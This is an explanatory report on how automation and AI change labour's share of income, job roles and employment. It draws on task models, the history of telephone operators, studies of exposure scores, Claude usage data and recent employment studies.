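Suppose N is 1 and machines do every task up to 0.4. Labour's share is 60%. If machines advance to 0.5, it falls to 50%. Now suppose new kinds of work raise N to 1.05. The oldest tasks drop out of use, so tasks now run from 0.05 to 1.05, and people do those above 0.5. Labour's share recovers to 55%. Another 0.05 of new tasks would bring it back to 60%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss from 60% to 50% the displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks and workers' share of income falls. The recovery to 55% is the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks "reinstate labor into a broader range of tasks" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, *Automation and New Tasks*, 2019). Both effects concern income and the demand for labour, so the displacement effect is narrower than displacement in general, which also includes the transfer of decisions.

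Workers can receive a smaller share of income without being paid less, because automation also makes the economy more productive. If national income starts at 100, workers receive 60. The last column gives the national income needed to keep their total at 60.

| | I | N | Labour's share | Income needed to keep total wages at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 100 |
| After automation | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 120 |
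| After new tasks | 0.5 | 1.05 | 55% | 109 |

Total wages would fall from 60 to 52.5 if the automation raised income by only 5%, but rise to 70 if it raised income by 40%. So a machine that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces can be worse for workers than a much more productive one, at least while new human tasks keep appearing.

About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to figures that Autor and Thompson cite. But the gains from new kinds of work often go to people other than those who lost their jobs. Displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and during the Industrial Revolution working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

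AI could weaken the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are better than machines at new tasks, at least at first. If AI could do each new task as soon as it appeared, the automation threshold I would rise with N, and labour's share would not recover however many new tasks there were. Acemoglu asked in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" and said he did not think anyone knew yet. Autor and Thompson are more hopeful. They reject the idea that the amount of new expertise for people to master is fixed, but accept that demand for it may grow too slowly to make up for what people lose.

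In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) estimated the size of both effects using data from before generative AI. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%.

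Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to automation. These are large effects, but they are relative, so they don't show how often a group fell well behind the others while still earning more than before.

Inventory clerks lost tasks to computers while their numbers grew, which seems to contradict these results. Part of the explanation is that Autor and Thompson follow occupations, while Acemoglu and colleagues follow groups of people. If a bookkeeper loses a job to software and ends up counting stock for less money, the data on groups show a loss of pay, while the data on occupations show one fewer accounting clerk and one more inventory clerk. Anyone monitoring only occupations could therefore mistake displaced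 people for evidence of a thriving job market.

### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) used the task model to estimate AI's effect on the American economy over ten years. He relied on the standard growth accounting result that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving.

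Exposure scores from the early days of ChatGPT suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within the decade, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. In early experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, he put the total saving at about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

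He then reduced the estimate further, because the experiments had tested AI on fairly easy tasks. MIT's article reported the result as a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year, compared with average growth of about 2% a year since 1947. The forecast gain in national income was larger, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because companies would also invest in new equipment.

This was a careful estimate for its time, but its main inputs have changed. The exposure scores described chatbots that helped with single tasks, and AI agents can now carry out long sequences of work. The 23% came from research on computer vision by Maja Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues. Many of the systems they studied had to be built for one purpose, whereas a company can use a general language model for many tasks without training its own. The 27% came from experiments in which people did the work with AI's help.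 The saving can be much larger when an agent does the whole job, though the cost of checking its work offsets some of it.

Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up scientific research enough to matter within ten years, which is harder to defend in 2026. The estimate is sensitive to all these choices because it multiplies them. Doubling each of the exposed share, the profitable share and the cost saving would raise the gain eightfold, from 0.66% to about 5.3%. AI would then be doing or helping with 18% of tasks instead of 4.6%.

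The real gain will not necessarily be eight times larger, because better AI raises productivity only when organisations use it, and the forecast still has most of its ten years to run. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but adds an adoption timeline based on how comparable technologies spread in the past. It warns that its projections rest on limited data about AI's early effects.

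Even a perfect version of this forecast would reveal little about who makes decisions. A bank that lets AI approve loans might save only a little money, because approval takes a loan officer a few minutes, so the change would barely affect the result of Acemoglu's calculation.

### Could labour's share stand in for influence?

None of these models has a variable for authority. Their workers have skills, do tasks and earn wages, but the models cannot represent a worker's right to refuse a claim, overrule a machine or switch it off. Labour's share of income could still be a useful proxy for authority if people lost influence at about the same rate as income.

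There are good reasons to expect some connection between people's economic role and their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work and their taxes. Autor and Thompson think democracy depends partly on a belief that voters contribute to the economy, and they point out that American politics treats working-age adults without jobs harshly. They fear that a democracy in which most citizens seemed to be claimants "might not survive for long". They add that a steep fall in labour's share of income over the next decade or two could cause a political crisis while many people still had jobs.

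Their own historical evidence suggests a weaker connection. They note that most democracies, for most of history, let only landowning men vote. Most other people did essential work too, but it did not bring them a vote. Workers gained political power when they could turn their economic importance into pressure, for example through strikes or unions. A high labour share may help people win influence, but it does not guarantee it.

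The measure also weights tasks by what they cost, which is a bad guide to how much decision-making they involve. Suppose national income is 100 and wages make up 60 of it. The people who approve loans, settle insurance claims and rule on benefits earn 1 of that 60. If machines took over all of these decisions and the displaced workers found no other work, labour's share would fall by about one percentage point. If machines instead took over warehouse work that pays 10 in wages, it would fall by about ten points, though machines would have taken over far fewer decisions.

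Labour's share of income also doesn't show who earns the wages. The pay of a chief executive at an AI company counts as labour income, just like a cleaner's. If a small group of highly paid people directed most of the AI, labour's share could hold steady while everyone else lost income and influence.

Labour's share of income works better as a slow indicator for a whole country. It has declined in recent decades, especially in manufacturing, but is still roughly 60% in industrialised economies. A sharp fall would be a serious sign that governments and companies needed people less. For the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would more closely measure how much a government depends on its citizens' work. Neither figure would show whether staff at a single benefits office or bank had lost control of decisions, because they could lose control of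 every decision and still receive full pay.

A fall in labour's share could also raise a false alarm. Autor and Thompson propose giving every person a stake in productive assets from birth, so that people would own part of the machines that replaced their labour. They insist that these stakes should carry governance rights as well as an income. Even with labour's share close to zero, citizens who used those rights might still decide how companies used AI. Labour's share would be just as low if they received only dividends and had no say in what the companies did.

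## Telephone operators: how a role can end suddenly after gradual progress

Telephone operators were among the four fast-shrinking occupations that Autor and Thompson dropped from one of their tests. In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were operators. Their main task was call switching, or connecting callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. A machine that could do this had existed since 1889, when a Kansas City undertaker named Almon Strowger invented it.

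AT&T, the company that ran most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. The change took almost 60 years nationally, but only a few minutes in a typical small city, where engineers cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected them to automatic switching machines.

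### Before and after the changeover

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used those local dates to measure how automation affected operators. AT&T kept no central list of changeovers, so Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for announcements. They then used complete census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 cities that changed over by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. They included only cities with 100,000 people or fewer in 1920, because larger cities changed over one exchange at a time.

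The comparison is useful because the timing of the changeovers was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. But bigger cities tended to change over first, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes.

After a changeover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. The remaining operators tended to be older and more experienced, and they handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

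Tracking the women who lost their jobs was harder because most of them changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next using family trees that amateur genealogists had built online. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age and background.

Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. That is about a third of the share who would otherwise have stayed in the job. The 8-point gap is fairly small because turnover was up to 40% a year and most women would have left anyway. Women over 25 lost more, as they were about 7 points less likely to have any job at all, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

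A government survey from the time found that of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because they became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that new tasks can restore demand for labour. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Demand for office workers was also rising across the country, and telephone operating made up only about 2% of young women's jobs in these cities at any one time. A technology that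 affected many occupations at once could leave workers with far fewer alternative jobs.

### The national figures hid the local collapse

Anyone who tracked operators only through national totals would have been badly misled. The figures below come from Feigenbaum and Gross's census counts and AT&T's records. The last column covers young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mainly hired.

| | AT&T telephones on dial | Operators in all industries | Young operators in the telephone industry |
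|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost none | 140,000 | 92,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 205,000 | 108,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 194,000 | 42,000 |

During the 1920s AT&T put almost a third of its telephones on dial, but the number of operators still rose by 46%. The network was growing fast, and hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring operators for their own switchboards. Even in the 1930s the total fell by only about 5%, while the number of young operators in the telephone industry fell by 61%. The role survived nationally, but it largely stopped being a first job for young women.

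A task count would also have understated the change. An AT&T job classification from 1917 lists eight examples of operators' duties. Dial equipment took over roughly three of them, all part of connecting local calls, and left operators with duties such as long-distance work, quoting rates and giving information. Those three were under 40% of the listed duties but filled most of the working day.

Counting decisions would have shown little change, since callers chose whom to speak to both before and after dialling was introduced. But operators had some power over the connection. Strowger allegedly invented his switch because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was redirecting his calls. Dialling transferred that power to the caller, so in this case automation increased the public's control.

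People also noticed the change as it happened. Each changeover took two to three years to prepare, and newspapers announced the date because people had to know when to start dialling. Reporters also covered the job losses. The Labor Department's Women's Bureau published its survey of displaced operators in 1933, and Congress held hearings while automation was still under way. If anything, people expected automation to finish sooner than it did. A speaker in 1940 thought the telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took another 38 years.

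The change received this publicity partly because AT&T could not automate a city without giving every household a new telephone and teaching people to use it. A company that hands part of its office work to AI may not have to tell its customers anything.

### Why AT&T took so long

AT&T had money, expertise and its own equipment factory, and it was experimenting with automatic switching by 1902. The early machines were no cheaper or better than operators. But *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) argues that better machines would not have been enough, because almost everything else in the business depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped customers who were lost. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices around them.

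Even telephone numbers were an obstacle, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they couldn't dial a name. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial so that callers could spell the start of the exchange's name. It also had to rewire or replace buildings, hire different technicians and get regulators to approve new prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a simple model in which a firm saves money by automating a task but loses money when linked tasks use different methods. Suppose a call costs 85 cents when people do everything. Automating only the switchboard saves 10 cents, but the firm loses the 15 cents it saved by using one method throughout, so the cost rises to 90 cents. Automating the linked tasks as well saves another 10 cents and regains the 15, so the cost falls to 65 cents. The firm therefore waits to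 automate the switchboard until it can afford to automate the linked tasks too.

City size explains much of the remaining delay. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have about a billion and 2,000 have about two million. Manual switching became unmanageable in big cities long before it became a problem on Santa Catalina Island, which had about 2,000 residents when its operators were replaced. In Britain and Australia, the state ran the telephones. Britain closed its last manual exchange 64 years after opening its first automatic one, and Australia took 79 years.

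### Roles that outlived their tasks

Few occupations disappear completely. The economist James Bessen of Boston University examined the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, according to Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*. Others disappeared for different reasons. Boarding-house keepers lost their customers, and telegraph operators' technology became obsolete, according to Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 occupations were lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence.

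The job of elevator operator also disappeared long after a machine could do it. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable riding in one.

Bessen's finding is often used to reassure people about AI, and it does show that jobs usually contain something a machine can't do. But Bessen counts an occupation as displaced only if it disappears, so one that lost 95% of its workers would still count as a survivor. Bessen lists only one occupation as eliminated, and it isn't telephone operators, even though automation ended most of the young women's operator jobs in city after city.

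Bessen's best-known example of a role that survived is the bank teller. His *Learning by Doing* (2015), which Feigenbaum and Gross cite as a parallel to AT&T, describes how cash machines took over much of the tellers' work without reducing their total number. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, a bank with 50% more branches employs the same number. The remaining tellers spent more of their time advising customers and selling them services.

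Teller employment in the United States has fallen substantially since about 2010, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Cash machines had replaced a task inside the branch, but banking apps remove much of the reason to visit one. In 2005, three decades of good evidence could have led an observer to conclude that tellers were safe from automation.

### When the parts of a job multiply

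Two economic models from 2026 explain how steady technical progress can suddenly change a role. One starts from work in which a single failure spoils the result. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe but not all of it.

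Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) applies the idea to a worker who splits a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The worker's output is the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

Suppose a worker has three tasks, and the finished product is worth 100 if all three are done perfectly. The worker reaches 50% quality on a task in a third of the day, 70% in half the day and 100% in the whole day. With no machines, the worker splits the day equally among the tasks, and the product is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 12.5. A machine for any one task costs 33. The table shows the value left after paying for the machines.

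| | Machines at 80% quality | Machines at 90% quality |
|---|---|---|
| No machines | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| One machine | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| Two machines | −2 | 15 |

When the machines' quality is 80%, the employer buys none. At 90% it buys two, although buying only one would still be less profitable than buying none. Two are profitable because the worker can then spend the whole day on the last task and do it perfectly. The worker therefore goes from three tasks to one in a single step, even though the machines improved gradually.

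The worker in this example keeps the job because automating the last task as well would lose money. Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can even rise under partial automation, because the remaining task limits the value of all the others. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up the risk to each task separately, will overstate displacement in such jobs.

*Workflows and Automation* describes a similar pattern with a different cause. Workers often learn from one task how to do another, so they may keep doing work that a machine could do. Automating the first few of these related tasks then changes output little or not at all, and automating the rest has a larger effect.

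### Handing over a run of steps

In the other model, the need to check AI's work causes the jump. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. A person can check the result of a single step done by AI, or let AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last.

If three consecutive steps each take a person 10 minutes, and checking AI's version of any one step takes 12, even a perfect AI isn't worth using on a single step. But if one 12-minute check covers all three steps, a perfect AI cuts the person's time from 30 minutes to 12.

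Real AI makes mistakes, so in the model the person sends failed work back and rechecks it until it succeeds. If AI gets each step right with probability q, the whole run succeeds with probability q³, and the expected checking time is 12/q³ minutes. At q = 73% this is almost 31 minutes, so the person keeps all three steps. At 74% it is 29.6 minutes, so one percentage point of improvement moves all three steps to AI.

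The employer saves only 24 seconds at that point, so productivity figures would barely change when a person stopped doing the work. The saving depends entirely on checking less. If someone still checked every step, the job would take at least 36 minutes and AI would do none of it. With the single check, nobody looks at the first two steps, which Demirer and colleagues, writing of the workers, say run "entirely beneath their awareness". In the model, the final check catches any failure. Where an early mistake can produce a plausible final result, a real check would have to take longer or miss some errors.

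A chain can even include a step that people do better than AI. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, but the fastest arrangement still gives it all three steps, taking 15.6 units of time instead of 35.4. Having a person do the middle step would lose the benefit of handing over a time-consuming earlier step that AI does reliably.

### Do real workers use AI this way?

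Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, matched to the task lists in O\*NET. Those lists don't give the tasks' order, so the researchers had a language model work out a likely order for each occupation. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement and order handling, for which practitioners had recorded the sequence.

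Steps done with AI were next to each other more often than chance would produce. The researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that a task was about 5 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was. This is a sizeable difference, given that people used AI for only about 13% of all the tasks. Whether a task two places away was done with AI made almost no difference once the researchers allowed for the type of occupation or task.

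In the business catalogue, AI did a smaller share of the steps where those it could help with were scattered. The same test on O\*NET occupations showed no clear effect, perhaps because the order of the steps was a guess, which is too rough for this test.

Something else could explain these associations. For example, a worker who likes AI might use it for everything in one part of the job. The chains were also short, averaging 1.45 steps in the O\*NET data. But the usage data date from 2025, and the average has probably risen since then because agents can now carry out much longer sequences.

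### What an average of task scores misses

Two hypothetical jobs each have six 10-minute steps. In both, AI can do three steps perfectly and can't do the other three at all, so both have an exposure score of 50%. In the first job, the three steps AI can do come in a row, so AI does them all with a single 12-minute check, and displacement by tasks is 50%. In the second, they alternate with the steps AI can't do, so each would need its own 12-minute check. Because the check would take longer than the step itself, AI does none of them and displacement by tasks is zero.

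No simple correction would fix the average, because it is too high for the alternating job and too low for an operator whose few automated duties filled most of the day. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that ignoring how employers redesign jobs can bias exposure-based estimates in either direction. Researchers have to measure that bias from observed changes in job boundaries.

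An average can also barely move just before a large change. If AI's success rate on each step of the three-step run rose from 65% to 73%, a score based on ability would rise slightly and a count of automated tasks would stay at zero. Neither would show that one more percentage point would shift the whole run to AI. Someone monitoring a workflow could estimate how close it is to that threshold from how long each step takes, how long a check takes and how often AI succeeds.

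Recording the number of steps between human checks would also help. In the three-step job, that number would jump as soon as the employer handed over the run of steps, even if the worker kept the post and still signed off the result. Employers could get this number from their own records of who did what. Official task lists can't supply it, since O\*NET doesn't record the order of the tasks or the points at which a person checks them.

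## American jobs since 2013: risk forecasts, AI usage and employment figures

O\*NET also supplied the data for the best-known forecast of job automation, *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford put 47% of US employment at high risk from computers. Three years later, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at about 9%. The estimates differ mainly because Frey and Osborne gave every occupation a single score, while Arntz and her colleagues scored individual workers by the tasks they reported doing, not because the teams disagreed much about what machines could do.

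### Why 47% became 9%

Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 of 702 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they and a group of machine learning researchers felt surest about. They labelled each job as a whole, as either automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to predict these labels from nine job characteristics that seemed hard for machines, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The algorithm gave every occupation a probability of being automated, perhaps within a decade or two. Occupations with a probability above 70% were classed as "high risk".

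A score for a whole job is hard to interpret. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, asked whether a job score of 87% means that every task is 87% automatable, or that machines can do 87% of the tasks and none of the rest. They tried to estimate each task's probability of automation from the job scores by assuming that similar tasks in different jobs have similar probabilities. For judges, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at 40%, the calculation gave a probability of 100% for "write decisions on cases" and zero for sentencing defendants.

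The exercise also revealed odd scores for some jobs. Frey and Osborne had given managers of pay and benefits a 96% chance of automation, but similar tasks in other jobs implied 9%. They had given supervisors of factory workers 1.6%, but similar tasks implied 83%, and Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the true figure was somewhere in between.

Arntz and her colleagues used an international survey in which people described their own work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores related to the tasks people reported, then calculated a score for each person. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a score of 98%, for example, but only 24% of the clerks in the survey worked without any teamwork or face-to-face contact.

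Much of the drop from 47% to 9% comes from applying the 70% cut-off to people instead of occupations. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 72%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high-risk. If 80 of them have individual scores of 68% and the other 20 have 88%, the average is still 72%, but only 20 people are above the cut-off. Arntz and her colleagues took their view of the technology from Frey and Osborne, so the 9% is not an independent check on that view.

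### How the 47% forecast has fared

The United States had about 136 million payroll jobs in 2013 and more than 155 million in 2025, so it did not lose anywhere near half its jobs. That doesn't quite refute Frey and Osborne's forecast. They estimated which jobs computers could take over and left out new jobs, and two decades from 2013 would end in 2033. But forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, point to a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

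The forecast looks worse on which jobs were at risk. Brandes and Wattenhofer found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities fell sharply as a job's required education rose. With language models, the pattern has reversed. By Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, people with graduate degrees make up 17.4% of the quarter of workers whose tasks Claude does most, but 4.5% of the workers whose tasks hardly appear in its usage data. Frey and Osborne gave application developers a 4% chance of automation, but software is now the work people most often hand to AI. Originality and persuasion no longer look like safe barriers to automation either, since people routinely ask chatbots for stories and marketing copy.

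### The 50% test

Most forecasts since 2023 start from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 applied this test to the activities in O\*NET. By this measure, about 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Exposure Scores*.

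These figures describe time that AI could save, but they don't show whether a person would still be in charge of the task. For example, authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacists counts as fully exposed whether a doctor uses AI to fill in the form or a clinic lets AI approve the refill.

Eloundou and colleagues gave a task full credit if a language model could meet the test alone and, by convention, half credit if it needed extra software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show in *Who Counts as Exposed?* how much the results depend on this convention. Two hypothetical jobs, each with ten equally long tasks, illustrate the problem. In job A, a language model alone can speed up five tasks and can't help with the rest. In job B, it can speed up two tasks alone and seven more with extra software.

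| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Exposure of job A | Exposure of job B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 50% | 55% |
| Full | 50% | 90% |

One job can be more exposed to AI than another if only existing tools count, but less exposed if software that nobody has built yet also counts. Mouchel and colleagues re-rated all the O\*NET tasks with seven newer models and adjusted the results to match real usage. They counted fewer exposed workers than under the 2023 scores when tasks that need unbuilt software got half credit, but more when those tasks got none. No data could settle how much credit to give such tasks.

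### When the raters disagree

Newer models give widely different results when they rerun the 2023 test. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three models the same tasks and instructions, and the average exposures differed by a factor of 3.6. The models rated from 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks as exposed, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. One model put 3% of occupations in the high-risk group and another put 51% there. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

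The choice of rater also changed conclusions about employment. Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on county employment. With the same employment data, one model's ratings gave a significant negative effect and another's gave a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero.

The models agreed most on purely physical and purely linguistic work. Lund and colleagues report that they disagreed most over supervisory roles and jobs that mix physical and mental work. Supervisors were also among the oddest cases in Brandes and Wattenhofer's check of the 2013 scores, and Autor and Thompson's vocabulary measure of expertise failed for managers. Three different methods have thus had trouble with jobs that consist largely of judgement, and studying who makes decisions requires good figures for those jobs.

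Better instructions can reduce the disagreement. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel and colleagues found that changing only a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, altered its labels for more than 20% of tasks. When they also gave the model news reports and research abstracts about what AI could do, under 1.6% of labels changed. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through trial-and-error training. Three recent models using this test produced average scores of 29, 29 and 33, and their highest-ranked occupations were largely the same.

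However, raters can agree even when they are using the wrong test. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* had correlations above 0.9 with the 2023 scores across all occupations, but only about 0.4 among tasks without a physical barrier. Much of the apparent agreement was therefore that AI can't do physical work, which few people dispute.

The ranking also depends on how tasks are weighted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recalculated the 2023 ranking by the time each task takes, and 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list. Analytical jobs tended to replace clerical ones. A government that had planned retraining for the original 25 would have spent much of the money on the wrong people. A sensible response is to combine scores, as a 2025 analysis by Frank and colleagues did. Lund and colleagues report that five scores together explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment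 risk between occupations, and that no single score did well alone.

### What people hand to Claude

Usage records avoid some of this guesswork because they cover work that people gave to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory used Anthropic's records of Claude to build a measure called observed exposure. They count a task if it appears often enough in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as exposed. A task gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. The measure then weights each task by its share of working time.

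Suppose a job has three tasks. Claude does one that fills 40% of the day, helps with another that fills 20%, and has no recorded use in the third. The job's observed exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

Computer programmers scored highest on this measure, at 75%, and data entry clerks scored 67%. Claude covered 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while Eloundou and colleagues' scores suggested that 94% was possible. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure.

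The measure has two important gaps. It counts a task as zero if raters thought it impossible in 2023, however often people now give it to Claude. Such tasks made up only about 3% of the usage in Massenkoff and McCrory's data, but that share could grow as AI improves. The records also cover only one company's products, so they leave out, for example, a lawyer's use of a specialised legal service.

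The mix of users can change the results too. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared AI usage with the government's job projections for 2024 to 2034. In data from December 2024, the occupations that used Claude most had somewhat better projected growth, though the link could have been due to chance. In data from February 2026, the occupations that used it most had significantly worse projected growth. The projections were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from who was using Claude and what they used it for.

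The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular report on Claude usage, also measures how much Claude decides for itself. It rates the autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites and games score high because there are many acceptable ways to make them.

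Claude had an average of 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming agents, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work, and the rest came from a different mix of work. The typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. A task count would include one AI-assisted post in both cases and would not show that the Claude Code user gave no further direction after the first prompt.

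This is the closest any of these sources comes to counting decisions, but most of the choices it covers are about how to make something. A high rating also doesn't mean that a choice has serious consequences. Picking a website's layout can earn a high rating, while a one-line recommendation to refuse a loan, which matters far more to the people affected, might earn a low one. The index also can't show whether the user read the result before acting on it.

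Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job, but over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. The respondents were far from typical workers, since about 30% were in computing and mathematical jobs and only 12% were women. Still, their worry about junior staff fits the employment figures.

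### What the employment figures show

The broadest test of AI's effect on roles is whether people are moving between occupations faster than usual. The Budget Lab at Yale University measures this through the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If a country with 100 workers loses four clerks and gains four nurses, its mix has changed by 4%. The researchers wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the most vulnerable occupations should be losing workers. Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, they found broad stability instead. The mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes them as saying the faster change began before AI was widely used.

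The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Massenkoff and McCrory similarly found that, since late 2022, the unemployment rate for the most exposed quarter of workers had hardly changed relative to the rate for workers with no exposure. Their method could detect differences of about one percentage point but could have missed smaller ones. A white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in exposed jobs from 3% to 6% would have been obvious.

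Researchers in Denmark can run a more detailed test because they can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links these for about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Chatbots had spread widely by late 2024 but had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above about 1%. Users saved only around 3% of their working time. The study is strong evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about agents that can do a day's work from one prompt.

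The results change when researchers separate workers by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers left out technology companies. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have since found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

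Both results can be right. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their number falls by 16%, the occupation shrinks by only 1.3%. A little growth among older staff would offset the loss entirely. Similarly, heavy losses among young telephone operators in the 1930s barely showed in the national total.

Most of the decline seems to come from companies hiring fewer young people, which unemployment figures don't show well. Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in unemployment among young people in exposed occupations, but the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs in those occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022. That fall was only just statistically significant. Some of the people not hired may have stayed in an old job, taken a different one or gone back to college. By November 2026, Irwin and Brown were also reporting in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026)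 that AI's effects might be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

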